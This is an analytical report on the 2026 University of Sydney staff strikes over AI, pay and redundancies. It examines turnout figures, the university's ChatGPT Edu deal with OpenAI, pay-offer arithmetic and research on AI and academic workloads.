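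CPSU NSW did not join the strike, and its professional staff members were among those still working. Its *Advice regarding industrial action next week* (2026) warned members that they would lose pay if they stayed away. It also told them not to do strikers' usual work or work extra hours to clear any backlog, both of which would have helped management soften the strike's effects.

### Student support

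Student organisations broadly supported the strike. The Students' Representative Council closed its offices for the day and held a bake sale, giving part of the proceeds to the union's strike fund. The University of Sydney Union, a student organisation, also endorsed the strike, and its food outlets closed.

Nellist listed more than a dozen other student groups in favour. Some were subject societies, such as those for political economy and for philosophy, politics and economics. Others were political factions, including Labor Left and Socialist Alternative, which would be expected to support a strike. No one polled ordinary students, many of whom may have minded losing a day's classes.

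The council's general secretary, Vince Tafea, argued that "staff working conditions are student learning conditions". That is a good argument about class sizes and paid time for tutors to answer questions, but it applies less obviously to redundancy pay. Students who joined in took some risk, because the council was still asking the university to promise not to penalise them for missing classes or assessments.

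### The university's response

Management called the strike "premature". Talks on AI had begun only in June. The university said that it supported members' right to strike but that its position would change only through "constructive discussion and good faith bargaining".

An employer would probably say this whether or not the strike had worried it, so the statement is poor evidence of the strike's effect. The direct financial pressure was small, because the university could not lawfully pay strikers and so saved a day's wages for each of them, and students had already enrolled for the semester. A one-day strike mainly shows that members might be willing to do more.

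A university spokesperson also argued against putting AI rules in the enterprise agreement, saying the university's AI policies should be able to change as needed rather than stay fixed for the agreement's three-year term, according to the Shepparton News. That is a weak objection to the union's claims for training and consultation.

### How many people took part

The turnout figures differ partly because they count different things. Journalists used "hundreds" and "thousands" before the strike began, and Campus Review's *USYD workers strike today over AI and governance concerns* used both in its first two sentences.

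| Figure | What it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| "Hundreds" | Staff expected to strike, two days beforehand | FBC News |
| "Thousands" | Staff expected to strike | HRD; McNamara |
| "Thousands" and "hundreds" | Staff on strike that day | Campus Review |
| Roughly 2,000 | Union members who stopped work | The News International |
| About 2,000 | Strikers, as estimated by "union-friendly sources" | Future Campus |
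| Nearly 2,000 | Staff who marched | Daily Baltic |
| About 500 | Union members on picket lines | The News International |
| About 500 | Staff and students on picket lines | World Socialist Web Site |

The best estimate is about 2,000 strikers, but all three mentions of that figure may well come from one count by the union or its supporters. Daily Baltic probably mistook the number of strikers for the number of marchers. The university could produce a better figure from its pay records, though the reports do not include one.

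Future Campus compared the figure of 2,000 strikers with a workforce of around 10,000, which would mean that one in five staff went on strike. It considered this unimpressive for a dispute that a Sydney Morning Herald headline had called an "AI jobs war", but noted that only union members could take part.

If about 500 people picketed, at most a quarter of the strikers were among them, and fewer if many of the picketers were students. Members could strike without attending the 7 am picket.

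### The survey of trust in the university

As the strike began, reporters circulated a result from an internal survey in the faculty of arts and social sciences. According to the World Socialist Web Site, which gave the fullest account, zero per cent of the staff who responded agreed that they trusted the university to serve "the best interests of staff, students and the broader community".

The statement does not mention AI. The News International reasonably described it as a question about trust in management, but its headline wrongly put "AI trust" at zero. A lecturer could have disagreed with the statement because of restructures, casual employment or the restrictions on campus protest, without having any opinion about AI.

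The statement also combines three groups, so someone who trusted the university to look after students but not staff could not agree with it. Neutral answers count as not agreeing, so zero agreement does not mean that everybody distrusted the university.

The two reports do not give the number of respondents, the response rate, the dates of the survey or who conducted it. The News International said only that the results had come out that week. The sample size affects how much a figure of zero shows. If one in ten of the faculty's staff trusted the university, a random sample of 20 people would include none of them about one time in eight, but a random sample of 300 would almost never miss them all. The figure could also have been rounded down to zero, as it would be if one person out of 300 trusted the university.

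Staff who answer a workplace survey are rarely a random sample, and those with a grievance may be more likely to respond. Even so, this result would be unlikely in a faculty with much goodwill towards its leaders, unless very few people replied. It is reasonable to conclude that trust was low among those who answered, but not that nobody in the faculty trusted the university.

The Students' Representative Council, which was campaigning for the strike, cited other evidence of discontent from a national census of university staff wellbeing earlier in 2026. The census put 70 per cent of Sydney staff in conditions with a high or very high risk of psychological harm. That result is also about work in general.

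### Was it the first academic strike over AI?

Daily Baltic called the stoppage "Australia's first academic strike over AI" in a headline. Its source was the Estonian public broadcaster, ERR, which is far removed from the dispute. The word "academic" is also slightly inaccurate, because the strikers included professional staff.

The phrase "over AI" is the larger problem, because members were also striking for higher pay, an end to forced redundancies, equal redundancy pay and more secure work for casual staff. Nellist's report opened with working conditions and the 20 per cent pay claim. The union listed AI protections first among the deadlocked issues on its website, but second in its strike leaflet.

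The strike would probably have happened without the AI claim. The old agreement had expired, and management was refusing to rule out forced redundancies. The same branch had struck for nine days in the previous bargaining round, when AI was not a major issue. It seems less likely that 2,000 people would have given up a day's pay over AI if the parties had settled everything else.

NTEU members at another Australian university, the University of Technology Sydney, had already stopped work in March 2026 during a negotiation that included AI. Clarry and Zhu (2026) reported that the university's chief operating officer, Glen Babington, had defended its proposals on several bargaining issues, including the regulation of AI. AI does not seem to have been the main issue in that strike, though the University of Sydney dispute also involved other issues.

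A weaker claim may be true, which is that Sydney's was the first university strike in Australia that the general press treated mainly as a dispute about AI. The union had reason to encourage this coverage, since people outside universities were more likely to be interested in AI than in redundancy scales. Peter Chen, then speaking as branch president, described higher education as an early example of how AI would change work in every industry. The strikers likewise compared education to the canaries miners once used to detect poisonous gas.

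### The "Luddite" criticism

The day before the strike, the financial commentator David Llewellyn-Smith ridiculed the union's log of claims in a MacroBusiness piece headlined "Let AI destroy university Luddites". He called the log "a beauty".

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s, and their name is now an insult for people who oppose new technology. The demand in the log for protection against "any adverse effects" of AI is easy to call Luddite, because almost any useful technology has some adverse effect on someone's job.

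The union's more specific demands and statements were less hostile to AI and amounted to conditional acceptance of it. The union wanted the university to train staff when it introduced new systems, which assumes that it would introduce them. Future Campus quoted the branch as seeking protection against "unregulated AI", and Vince Caughley, the union's state secretary, said the major concern was the "extraordinarily cavalier way" in which management was proceeding.

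Damien Cahill, the NTEU's outgoing national leader, told Future Campus that AI could already do much of an academic's job, "albeit imperfectly", from designing curricula to preparing classes and marking. A union that believes AI can do some of its members' work has more reason to bargain over it.

Still, the criticism has some force. Caughley accused management of having "drunk the AI Kool-Aid", and described AI avatars in teaching as part of a slow removal of academics. A ban on automated systems without human oversight would also rule out some uses of AI even if they worked well. The union was open to AI as a tool for staff but much less open to it as a substitute, even where a substitute might be cheaper or give students faster help.

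### The ChatGPT Edu agreement

On 14 September, twelve days after the strike, Mitchell reported that the university had reached an agreement with OpenAI. The agreement would give all students and staff, more than 70,000 people, access to ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT for universities with added privacy and administrative controls. They could use it for teaching, research and day-to-day operations.

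The university planned to introduce access in stages, with training and support, but Mitchell did not report any dates or which groups would come first. OpenAI would not train its models on the university's data, and the university's existing Responsible AI Framework would apply to how people use ChatGPT. None of the reported safeguards would prevent a manager from using ChatGPT to reduce the number of staff.

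The agreement created a new, direct relationship with OpenAI that covered the whole university, including its administration. It changed the technology less than its size suggests. Staff and students had been able to use Microsoft Copilot since 2024, and Cogniti, which remained the university's preferred classroom tool, already ran on OpenAI's models.

Mark Scott, the vice-chancellor, said the university was being "pragmatic about the opportunities and risks of AI". He said the agreement was meant to prepare graduates for work, equip researchers, and make the university's systems and processes "easier to navigate". The last aim is the closest to the union's concerns, because many professional staff spend much of their time helping people navigate those systems.

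OpenAI supported the case with a survey it had commissioned of 1,018 Australian university students, in which 81 per cent said they used AI several times a week and 79 per cent wanted more chances to use advanced AI tools on real projects. The company had an obvious interest in these results, though heavy student use is easy to believe. If most students already use personal accounts, a university service with better privacy terms and equal access has clear advantages. But OpenAI did not survey staff, and student demand for a tool does not show how it affects them.

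### The sustainability fund and the price

As part of the agreement, the university committed A$1 million of its own money to an AI Sustainability Research and Innovation Fund, which would support research into measuring and reducing the environmental effects of AI.

One of CPSU NSW's claims was for limits on AI use in line with the university's sustainability goals. Research from the fund could eventually help the university set such limits, but the fund itself does not restrict AI use, and the university was giving more than 70,000 people another AI system to use.

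Mitchell did not report what the university would pay OpenAI. According to ACS Information Age, the University of New South Wales (UNSW) declined to reveal the cost of its 2025 contract, while California State University committed about A$25 million for more than 500,000 students, or no more than A$50 a student. At that rate, access for 70,000 people would cost A$3.5 million, but Sydney might have paid much more or less because prices, contract lengths and usage limits vary.

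The price of the agreement mattered in the bargaining because staff were hearing arguments about what the university could afford. The A$1 million for research alone was more than three times the additional $300,000 that CPSU NSW had requested for staff development. This does not prove that the money would be better spent on staff, but nobody outside the deal can weigh its cost against the savings or benefits the university expects without knowing the full amount.

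### What consultation took place?

Scott said the university was "working alongside our students and staff" to build their confidence and skills. This describes support for people who will use the system, but does not establish that the university asked them whether to buy it. Mitchell's report does not mention any consultation with the unions before the agreement and includes no comment from either union.

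Caughley complained about a lack of consultation two weeks before the OpenAI agreement became public. The complaint concerned the university's general approach, so it does not show whether there was consultation on the agreement. In its October statement, NTEU NSW called management's approach to AI "emblematic of the corporatised nature of university management".

The timing supports the union. An agreement covering 70,000 people takes time to negotiate, so the university was probably talking to OpenAI while it was bargaining with the unions over AI. It also announced the deal about two months before it was due to finish its AI strategy, on which it had invited comment in August. Staff could still influence how ChatGPT Edu was used, but the university had already decided to provide it.

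The university may still have complied with the 2023 enterprise agreement, since it could argue that an optional chatbot had no significant effect on anyone's job. By relying on its existing framework, it may also have avoided having to consult the joint committee about a new policy. The union would have a stronger case if a department later redesigned jobs around the system.

Under a clause like Western Sydney University's, management could still have signed the agreement, but it would have had to consider the views of staff first.

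### The agreement at UNSW

The University of Sydney was following UNSW, another large university in the same city. On 9 September, Lagonsin (2026) reported in *OpenAI & UNSW Sydney launch ChatGPT Edu for 80,000* that an agreement covered all of UNSW's students and staff. OpenAI described this as its largest ChatGPT education deployment in the Asia-Pacific region and its first strategic education collaboration in Australia.

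The word "strategic" is important to that second claim because La Trobe University in Melbourne already had its own deal with OpenAI. *La Trobe and OpenAI landmark collaboration drives AI inclusion and innovation* (2025) announced 5,000 ChatGPT Edu licences for 2026 and 40,000 by 2027, and it too described the deal as a major collaboration.

UNSW had started with its employees. Templeton and Holman (2025) reported in *UNSW Sydney inks Australia's biggest ChatGPT Edu deal with OpenAI* that it had bought 10,000 licences for permanent and fixed-term staff. That description leaves out casual staff, who do much of the tutoring at Australian universities. Sydney promised access to "every student and staff member" from the outset, which should include casuals, though casual tutors would also need paid time to learn the system.

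More is known about UNSW's terms. iTnews' *UNSW reveals new measures to deal with AI cheating* reported that the university would pay for tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes, within a fair-use limit, rather than buy a licence for each person. This saves money if many people rarely log in, but could become expensive if use is heavy. It is unclear whether Sydney pays in the same way.

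UNSW's data protections are similar to Sydney's, with ChatGPT Edu set by default to keep what people type out of OpenAI's training data. Their approaches to assessment are also similar. UNSW planned to label each task according to whether students can, can't or must use AI, while Sydney divides tasks into secure and open ones. UNSW's "must" category goes a little further than Sydney's open tasks, in which students may generally use AI but do not always have to.

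By November, OpenAI's *Australian universities are creating AI-native graduates* named Sydney, UNSW, La Trobe and Adelaide University as collaborators. Adelaide is the most relevant of the four to the Sydney dispute because its first enterprise agreement treats AI as a form of major workplace change, so management there was willing both to work with OpenAI and to mention AI in its agreement with staff.

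## The strike of 22 October 2026 and the negotiations since

The negotiators settled at least one subject in the seven weeks between the two strikes. Missen, citing the union's update on the talks of 6 and 7 October, reported an in-principle agreement on measures for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander staff. The September strike may have had little to do with the agreement, because CPSU NSW had already described progress on these measures in June, in discussions led by Indigenous representatives. It is unclear whether the agreement covers the NTEU's claim about AI and Indigenous cultural property.

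The other issues in dispute seemed much the same as in September. Missen listed academic freedom, change management, AI and "teaching associate" positions as key issues. The last are presumably the new teaching-only jobs that management wanted. Before the first strike, according to HRD, the union had complained on its website of deadlocks over AI, equal redundancy pay and forced redundancies. On 22 October NTEU NSW put pay at the top of its list of key issues, followed by AI and the rules for restructuring.

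The ChatGPT Edu agreement was the main change in the argument over AI. NTEU NSW accused management of rushing to announce it "without any meaningful consultation with staff and students", wording that does not rule out some consultation. The agreement gave the union a concrete example of a complaint it had previously made in general terms.

By 22 October, management also had a weaker case for calling a strike "premature", because the parties had first discussed AI 20 weeks earlier, on 2 June. Missen, whose newsletter openly favours unions, adds that management delayed the start of bargaining by six weeks. If so, management was partly responsible for how little time the parties had spent on AI before the first strike.

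### The second strike

Members held a two-hour stop-work meeting on 13 October, then struck for 24 hours on Thursday 22 October. The union called pickets for 7 am and a rally for 1 pm outside the Quadrangle, the university's main historic building.

The fullest account of the day comes from the World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to the union's leadership. It described the morning pickets as small and said strikers took them down before the rally, which drew about 400 staff, students and supporters. The union announced no further stoppages.

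There is no public count of strikers or cancelled classes, so nobody can say whether this strike was larger or smaller than the first. The 400 people at the rally cannot be compared with the 2,000 reported for September, because that figure was an estimate of how many people stopped work. September's 500 picketers would be a better comparison, but the October pickets were described only as "small", by a reporter who thinks the union is holding its members back and so has some reason to choose that word.

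The effect on teaching is also uncertain. A strike late in the semester leaves less time to make up missed classes before exams, so this one may have disrupted students more than the first. But the university had shown in September that it could move most classes online at short notice.

The university does not appear to have responded publicly to the second strike. Its last reported position was that it would keep bargaining and that ethical use of AI needs a "human-centred approach".

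At the rally, Vince Caughley, the union's state secretary, mainly attacked university managers but also mentioned federal underfunding. Sarah Kaine, a Labor member of the New South Wales upper house, gave the final speech. The union had also advertised Mehreen Faruqi, a senator and deputy leader of the Australian Greens, as a speaker, but it is unclear whether she spoke.

### John Buchanan's case on AI

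In the NTEU NSW statement, the branch president, John Buchanan, began the union's case by accepting that the university would use AI. He said members were "open to engaging with AI" and the union supported "considered" adoption in which people shared what had gone well and badly.

Buchanan's main argument for letting staff review AI systems was that these can raise "important ethical and not simply technical matters". If the university used software to predict which students were likely to fail, a technical team could measure how often the predictions were right. But it would have no special expertise in whether a tutor should tell a first-year student about the prediction, or whether that might discourage the student from trying. Teachers could offer useful advice on those questions, and they might notice the problem before anyone else.

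This is a good argument for consulting staff, but less obviously one for an enforceable right, because a sensible manager could consult teachers without one. The union also has to show that management will not reliably do so, and the OpenAI agreement was its best recent evidence of that.

Buchanan called the proposals "basic" and found management's resistance surprising. Consultation and review are modest demands, but once an enterprise agreement includes them, staff can start a formal dispute and hold up a project while they argue about whether the university followed the process. Management may have objected more to that possibility than to consultation and review themselves.

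Caughley added that the university employs some of the world's leading AI experts but would not guarantee them "a genuine say". A group of technical experts was already supporting the university's AI steering committee in 2024, so management was presumably getting some expert advice. However, management chooses its advisers, and experts it has not chosen have no right to be heard.

The union also said that AI tools were already increasing workloads, lowering the quality of work and making students less engaged. It presented these as its members' experiences and gave no data.

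### The remark about government ministers

Buchanan's most serious allegation was that staff were being told to trust an AI company that had been "less than direct" in telling the highest levels of the Australian government about problems with its systems. Buchanan asked why such companies would treat teachers and researchers any better if they keep senior ministers "in the dark".

Buchanan did not identify the company, the problem, the ministers or the date. The company is most likely OpenAI, since the same statement attacks the university's partnership with it. The allegation may refer to a real incident that the union expected readers to recognise, but the statement gives readers no way to check what the company knew or what it told the government, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's conduct.

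Even if the allegation is true, it supports some of the union's claims better than others. If a supplier hides faults, the university has good reason to test systems itself, require the supplier to report problems, and listen to staff who find them, which joint reviews could help it do. The allegation has less to do with whether AI should replace tutors, because a candid company could also sell the university a system that replaced them.

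### The inquiry into university governance

Kaine, who was present at the strike, chaired a state parliamentary inquiry into how universities are run, which followed a petition campaign by the NTEU, according to the World Socialist Web Site. Caughley said the inquiry had exposed "a damning record of poor decisions and failures of accountability" among university managers.

The union cited the inquiry because its case against AI policies depends heavily on whether staff can trust managers. An AI policy that managers can revise is fairly reasonable if they have good judgement and are held accountable for mistakes, but staff have more reason to want rights that managers cannot revise when bad decisions have gone uncorrected. Caughley said that making major decisions without scrutiny or staff involvement was "exactly how the sector got into this mess".

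The inquiry provides weaker independent support than it may seem to. Kaine is a former president of the NTEU's New South Wales division, and the union had campaigned for the inquiry. Neither fact makes the evidence given to the inquiry false, and a former union official may well know which questions to ask. Caughley also quoted no finding about Sydney's management or AI, and poor decisions at other universities are only indirect evidence of how Sydney would use a chatbot.

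Kaine told the rally that students and staff should have "a much bigger voice on university governing bodies". Sydney's governing body, the Senate, already has some elected staff and student members. Additional elected members could question a large AI contract before the university signed it. They would be less able to help a librarian whose duties were changing, because the Senate does not deal with individual jobs and its members must act in the interests of the whole university.

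The state Parliament could change the membership of the university's Senate, since the university operates under state law, but it could not write an AI clause into the enterprise agreement, which comes under federal law. The inquiry could therefore embarrass management during bargaining without giving the union a way to compel management to act.

### What management offered on pay

Management made its pay offer after 10 June, when CPSU NSW was still waiting for one. On 22 October, NTEU NSW said the offer was "just 3.4% per year". Four days later, the World Socialist Web Site reported it as 11.52 per cent, compared with the union's claim of 20 per cent over three years.

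The two figures do not match if both cover three annual rises. Each rise compounds on the one before, so three rises of 3.4 per cent come to 10.6 per cent. Three rises of 3.7 per cent come to 11.52 per cent, to two decimal places. The annual rises may therefore be 3.7 per cent, but other combinations give the same total, including 4 per cent followed by 3.6 and 3.5.

The two figures could also describe the same offer over different periods. An increase of 11.52 per cent over three years and three months averages 3.4 per cent a year. Staff had their last scheduled rise on 1 June 2026, and a three-year agreement that began in the spring would end a few months after June 2029. The union may have averaged the offer over the whole time from that rise to the end of the agreement, but this is a guess. Management might instead have improved its offer around the time of the strike, although no report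 mentions a better offer.

The figures below are for someone on A$100,000 who gets a rise at the start of each of the three years. The last row uses the claim members voted for in March, as reported by Red Flag, and assumes the third rise is the minimum of 5 per cent.

| Version | Average rise per year | Total rise | Salary in third year | Total pay over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, according to NTEU NSW | 3.4% | 10.6% | A$110,551 | A$320,866 |
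| Offer, according to World Socialist Web Site | 3.7% | 11.5% | A$111,516 | A$322,753 |
| Union's claim | 6.3% | 20% | A$120,000 | A$339,190 |
| Members' vote in March | 8.3% | 27.1% | A$127,050 | A$358,050 |

The two accounts of the offer differ by A$965 a year by the third year. Under either account, the offer is well below the union's claim, by about A$8,500 or A$9,400.

The table also shows that members voted for more than "25 per cent", because rises of 10, 10 and 5 per cent compound to 27.1 per cent. The national union's cap of 20 per cent therefore cut the third-year salary in the claim by about A$7,000 before management had responded.

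A union member on A$100,000 loses roughly A$385 for each full day on strike, or A$770 for the two strikes. An extra 0.8 percentage points on the first pay rise would recover that within a year, and the member would keep the higher salary afterwards. Solidarity thought the nine strike days of the last round had added 1.5 points to management's offer. If two days added anything close to that, they would be a good investment for a permanent employee, but a worse one for a casual tutor who had no work the next semester.

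### Is the offer below inflation?

Caughley called the offer "a pay rise below inflation" but gave no inflation figure. The agreement runs to about 2029, so whether the rise is below inflation depends mostly on future prices.

If inflation averaged 3 per cent, the union's version of the offer would give someone on A$100,000 a third-year salary worth about A$101,200 in 2026 money, a small real gain. At 4 per cent inflation the salary would be worth A$98,300, and at 5 per cent A$95,500. The World Socialist Web Site's version is about A$800 to A$900 better at each rate. The offer is a real pay cut if inflation averages more than 3.4 per cent under the union's version, or 3.7 per cent under the website's, and the union would need to argue that it will.

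The claim for 20 per cent goes well beyond keeping up with inflation unless prices rise by more than 6 per cent a year. Most of the difference is an attempt to recover real pay that staff lost earlier in the decade. That is reasonable to bargain for, but the union's public demand for a rise that "keeps up with inflation" does not describe it. The World Socialist Web Site criticised the claim, saying that 20 per cent falls far short of making up for years of real pay cuts.

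Management's offer is lower than any of the rises in the 2023 agreement, the smallest of which was 3.75 per cent. Staff were recovering from much higher inflation then, so the lower offer does not by itself show that management has become less generous.

### How the offer compares with other universities

NTEU NSW said that 3.4 per cent would be the lowest figure at any university that had completed bargaining in this round. Offers from two other universities in the state suggest that the difference is small.

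CPSU NSW's *University of Newcastle* (2026) reported in January that Newcastle had offered rises of 3.45 per cent, 3.3 per cent and 3.25 per cent over three years. Compounded, these come to 10.3 per cent, slightly less than the union's figure for Sydney's offer. The union side declined the offer and thought it could negotiate a better one. NTEU NSW's comparison is therefore right about Newcastle only if the final agreement improved on January's offer, though about 0.1 percentage points more a year would have been enough.

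At Newcastle, pay also moved slowly. In 2025 the university proposed extending its old agreements for a year with a 3.45 per cent rise in March 2026. CPSU NSW accepted and the NTEU refused, according to the University of Newcastle. After months of formal bargaining, the first rise in the January offer was still 3.45 per cent. The university had described that figure as "well above CPI", the consumer price index. A year later the NTEU described a nearly identical figure at Sydney as below inflation, though both descriptions may have been right when they were made.

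The University of Technology Sydney (UTS) is harder to classify. In *University of Technology Sydney Enterprise Bargaining and OSI* (2026), CPSU NSW rejected an offer of 3.25 per cent, apparently for each of four years. By mid-May the university had raised its offer to 14 per cent over four years, with more of the money early in the agreement, according to the union's *UTS Enterprise Bargaining* (2026).

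If UTS's 14 per cent is the sum of the separate rises, it averages 3.5 per cent a year, which is more than Sydney's 3.4 per cent. If it is the compounded total, the average is 3.3 per cent, which is less than Sydney's offer. UTS staff would also earn more over the four years if the larger rises came early than if the same total were spread evenly. The union's claim that Sydney's offer is the lowest could still be correct, but that depends on the final agreements and on how the rises are calculated.

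If the World Socialist Web Site's figure is right, Sydney's offer was above both of these. Neither version of the offer was unusually low compared with those in other Australian disputes that October. Missen reported that Qantas was holding to 3 per cent a year for its engineers, and that the private hospital operator Healthe Care had offered nurses 8.4 per cent over three years. Those workers were also taking industrial action, so the figures are some guide to what employers were offering but very little guide to what staff should accept.

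The offers at Newcastle and UTS suggest that Sydney will settle much closer to management's figure than to 20 per cent. The 20 per cent claim is probably an opening position. The union's University of Melbourne branch was also claiming 20 per cent, which is consistent with the figure coming from the national union. The union might also accept a smaller pay rise in return for enforceable AI terms, although neither side has publicly proposed such a trade.

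### Criticism from the left

MacroBusiness had attacked the union for obstructing AI, but the World Socialist Web Site attacked it for helping management introduce AI. The site belongs to the International Committee of the Fourth International, a Trotskyist organisation that wants workers to organise outside the existing unions, so it would probably oppose almost any deal the NTEU made.

It argues that the union's AI claims commit the union to nothing. In its view, consultation and joint review of AI would give officials "a role in overseeing its introduction alongside management" when they should be opposing the use of AI to cut jobs and intensify work. It cites Caughley's speech at the rally, in which Caughley condemned university executives but also told them that the union had experts to offer: "They need to invite us to help them."

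Joint review might go wrong if, for example, management proposed a chatbot that would halve the hours of casual tutors, and the union's representatives on the committee won only a slower rollout and a promise of training. When the tutors complained, management could reply that their own union had taken part in the decision. Something similar had already happened with teaching-only jobs, which the NTEU helped to create and later tried to limit.

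The union does not appear to have answered the site directly, but its leaders' public statements contain a reply. They do not deny wanting a role in how the university adopts AI. Caughley argued that "successful adoption" requires the expertise of staff, and Buchanan proposed that staff and management review problems, which need not involve union officials. On this view, the university will adopt AI anyway, and staff who take part can stop bad uses early instead of learning about the next system when management announces it, as they apparently did with ChatGPT Edu.

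The criticism depends mainly on whether a review can change the decision. If staff can suspend a system or take an unresolved objection to the Fair Work Commission, they have some power and the criticism is mostly wrong. If management listens and then does what it had planned, the union has accepted some responsibility for the result in exchange for information. The union's public statements about its proposal do not settle which would apply. It is therefore too early to say whether the criticism is right, but the criticism is a useful test of any clause the negotiators agree on.

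The World Socialist Web Site criticised the NTEU more broadly for fighting one university at a time. It reported that nearly 4,000 university jobs had been lost nationally in two years, which it did not attribute to AI, and that the union had responded with isolated strikes and long negotiations. In September it had made the same complaint about strikes in Sydney and Melbourne, accusing the unions of keeping the strikes separate and staying silent about the federal Labor government.

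Some of this separation comes from the law. The union was seeking a separate agreement at each university, and a strike was protected only if it supported the union's claims for that university's agreement. A strike against federal education policy would have had no legal protection. But the law does not require different strike dates. Melbourne members took action from 12 to 16 October, and Sydney members struck on 22 October. If both branches had met the legal conditions, they could have stopped work on the same day, which might have put more pressure on the government that funds both universities.

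Inviting Kaine also made it harder for the union to present itself as independent of Labor. The union would probably defend the invitation by saying that a government member who chairs an inquiry into universities has more influence over them than a critic outside Parliament. That is a sensible reason to invite a politician, but it does not answer the complaint that Caughley spent most of the speech on university managers and little on the government's funding.

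### From 23 October to early December

As of 5 December 2026, the latest public report on the dispute was the World Socialist Web Site's article of 26 October. No news outlet had reported a new offer, another strike, an application to the Fair Work Commission or an agreement.

Missen's newsletter, which had covered the October stop-work meeting, did not include Sydney among its headline disputes on 28 October or 2 December. This is weak evidence that nothing happened, because Missen follows dozens of disputes and asks readers to report action the newsletter has missed. Negotiators can also meet for weeks without announcing anything, and an application to the Commission may attract no press attention. A third one-day strike or a settlement would be less likely to go unreported.

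The silence could mean that the parties were close to a deal, or that both had decided to wait. The union has some reason to wait, because a strike would cancel few classes until teaching resumes after the summer break, around the end of February. From March 2027, either side could ask the Commission to declare the bargaining intractable, and such a declaration could end the legal protection for strikes soon after they became disruptive again.

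Management could put its offer to a vote of all staff before March without the unions' agreement, as it could have done at any point in the talks. The risk is that staff vote it down. Missen reported in October that workers at the casino company Crown had rejected a third agreement proposed by management, despite a generous sign-on bonus, and that more of them had voted No than on the previous one. Crown and the union were then due at the Commission to argue over whether their bargaining was intractable.

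Newcastle's negotiations lasted 15 months, with three strikes. Sydney's negotiators first met in April 2026, so talks of the same length would end in July 2027. By then many staff would have been using ChatGPT Edu for months under rules that management had written.

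## Evidence on AI, workload and jobs in universities

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives reasonable support to NTEU NSW's claim that AI tools increase staff workloads, but very little to its claims that they lower the quality of work and disengage students. There is also little evidence for management's view that AI saves staff time. Australian universities have announced thousands of job cuts, but none appears to have attributed them to AI.

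### Redesigning assessment

For *The wicked problem of AI and assessment*, Corbin, Bearman and colleagues interviewed 20 academics for about an hour each in the second half of 2024. All ran subjects at the same large, unnamed Australian university. Many were confused about how to respond to AI, and their workloads were heavy.

The researchers concluded that any solution involves trade-offs and works only in some circumstances and for a limited time, according to Times Higher Education's *AI easier to deal with if accepted as a ‘wicked problem’*. If so, teachers will have to redesign their assessments repeatedly, and a single grant of extra hours would not cover the work. Sydney's two-lane approach may reduce the problem, since supervised exams still work when better AI models come out, but its open tasks would need regular revision. Twenty interviews can show how AI adds work, but not how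 many academics it affects or how many hours they lose.

Surveys suggest that the redesign is widespread. Over 70 per cent of respondents to a survey reported by UTS (2026) had already changed their assessment or teaching because of generative AI. The related journal article, *Exploring disciplinary academics’ perspectives and practices regarding student academic writing*, describes a sample of only 58 academics from all faculties of one Australian university, so 70 per cent is about 41 people. The figure also counts any change, from rewriting one essay question to rewriting a whole course.

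In *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (2025), 62 per cent of the computing teachers surveyed did not agree that their workload left them time to learn about AI and integrate it into their courses. That figure includes teachers who neither agreed nor disagreed. In interviews, teachers who had redesigned courses said it took a lot of time, and a few spent their own money. Some had to mark creative work by hand in courses that had relied on automatic grading.

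The teachers who made large changes tended to have lighter teaching loads and access to staff or funding, which supports the union's objection to teaching-only jobs at Sydney.

### Handling suspected misuse

A plagiarism-detection company reported that more than half of Australian university assignments used AI, according to UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026). AI-detection tools estimate the likelihood that a text contains AI-assisted writing. They cannot show whether a student broke a rule, and many of these students may have declared that they used AI.

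Someone therefore has to check the doubtful cases. Australian Catholic University told Times Higher Education that misconduct referrals had risen since generative AI appeared, and that flagged submissions are reviewed further (*AI ‘double-edged sword’ increases anxiety among students*). The university did not say how long a review takes. If one essay in 20 needed half an hour of extra checking, a class of 200 would require five extra hours. A casual marker whose pay assumes a fixed time for each essay might do that work unpaid.

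Several academics have described the change without measuring it. Jha and Atif (2026), in *GenAI has turned teachers into auditors*, argue that policing AI use adds to teachers' workload and emotional strain. Suleymenova and Gribble (2026), in *Why the author matters*, write that people reading draft policies and colleagues' emails also wonder whether a person wrote them. Both are opinion pieces, but their authors teach at universities and the experience is probably common.

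It is less clear who does most of this work. According to an outline for a Monash University research project, women, early-career academics and staff in insecure jobs have long done a disproportionate share of universities' unrecognised work. The same may be true of work created by AI, in which case an average across all staff would understate the problem for casual tutors.

AI is only one of several pressures on staff. Between October 2025 and January 2026, researchers surveyed almost 11,500 staff at 42 universities about how well management protected their psychological health. The researchers rated conditions as risky for 76 per cent of staff, up from 62 per cent five years earlier, Times Higher Education's *Psychosocial risks at university ‘twice as bad as elsewhere’* reported. The lead researcher, Maureen Dollard, blamed factors including restructures, funding cuts and job insecurity.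 At Western Sydney University, professional staff told a union meeting that restructuring had increased their workloads, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2025). A rise in working hours since 2022 would therefore not by itself show that AI was the cause.

*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review published in September, concluded that there was not yet a stable estimate of the added teaching workload across institutions. The union is probably right that AI has created work for many teachers, but no one knows whether the average is one extra hour a week or six.

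### Do AI assistants save staff time?

UNSW ran the largest Australian trial of an AI assistant among university staff for which results are public. About 800 of its staff and a small number of students used ChatGPT Edu for 10 months. Templeton and Holman reported for the university that 98 per cent of participants wanted to keep their access. Staff used it to write case studies, create artificial datasets and build role-playing bots, including a virtual chief executive.

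The result shows that people liked having ChatGPT, but not that it saved them time, since few people would give up a free tool that was occasionally useful. UNSW published no measurements of hours, workload or quality of work, and no comparison with staff who had no access. It released the results while announcing its deal with OpenAI, so it had a reason to select favourable ones. In the same announcement, an OpenAI executive said AI was "freeing up more time for the truly human work of teaching", which the published results did not test.

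Results from interview studies are more mixed. In *How Physics Professors Use and Frame Generative AI Tools* (2025), half of the professors had saved time using AI to make graphs and other visuals, usually by having it write the code. Only three had tried it for literature reviews, mostly with poor results. They said checking its work took longer than doing the review from scratch.

The science and engineering academics in *STEM Faculty Perspectives on Generative AI in Higher Education* (2026) had a similar experience. Most used AI for tasks such as writing quizzes, but they spent more time checking material as well as less time creating it, so their workload had not necessarily fallen. Neither study timed participants' work, and both predate the strongest models of late 2026. Checking should take less time as AI becomes more accurate, although lecturers will still have to read a quiz before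 giving it to students.

A 2024 survey of more than 3,400 workers at 28 Australian universities found that 75 per cent of academics used AI but very few staff used it for routine tasks, according to Times Higher Education's *AI potential ‘squandered by universities’ risk-focused approach’*. This suggests that many staff were not using AI for the work it was most likely to speed up. Universities have since bought ChatGPT for everyone, so use has probably risen.

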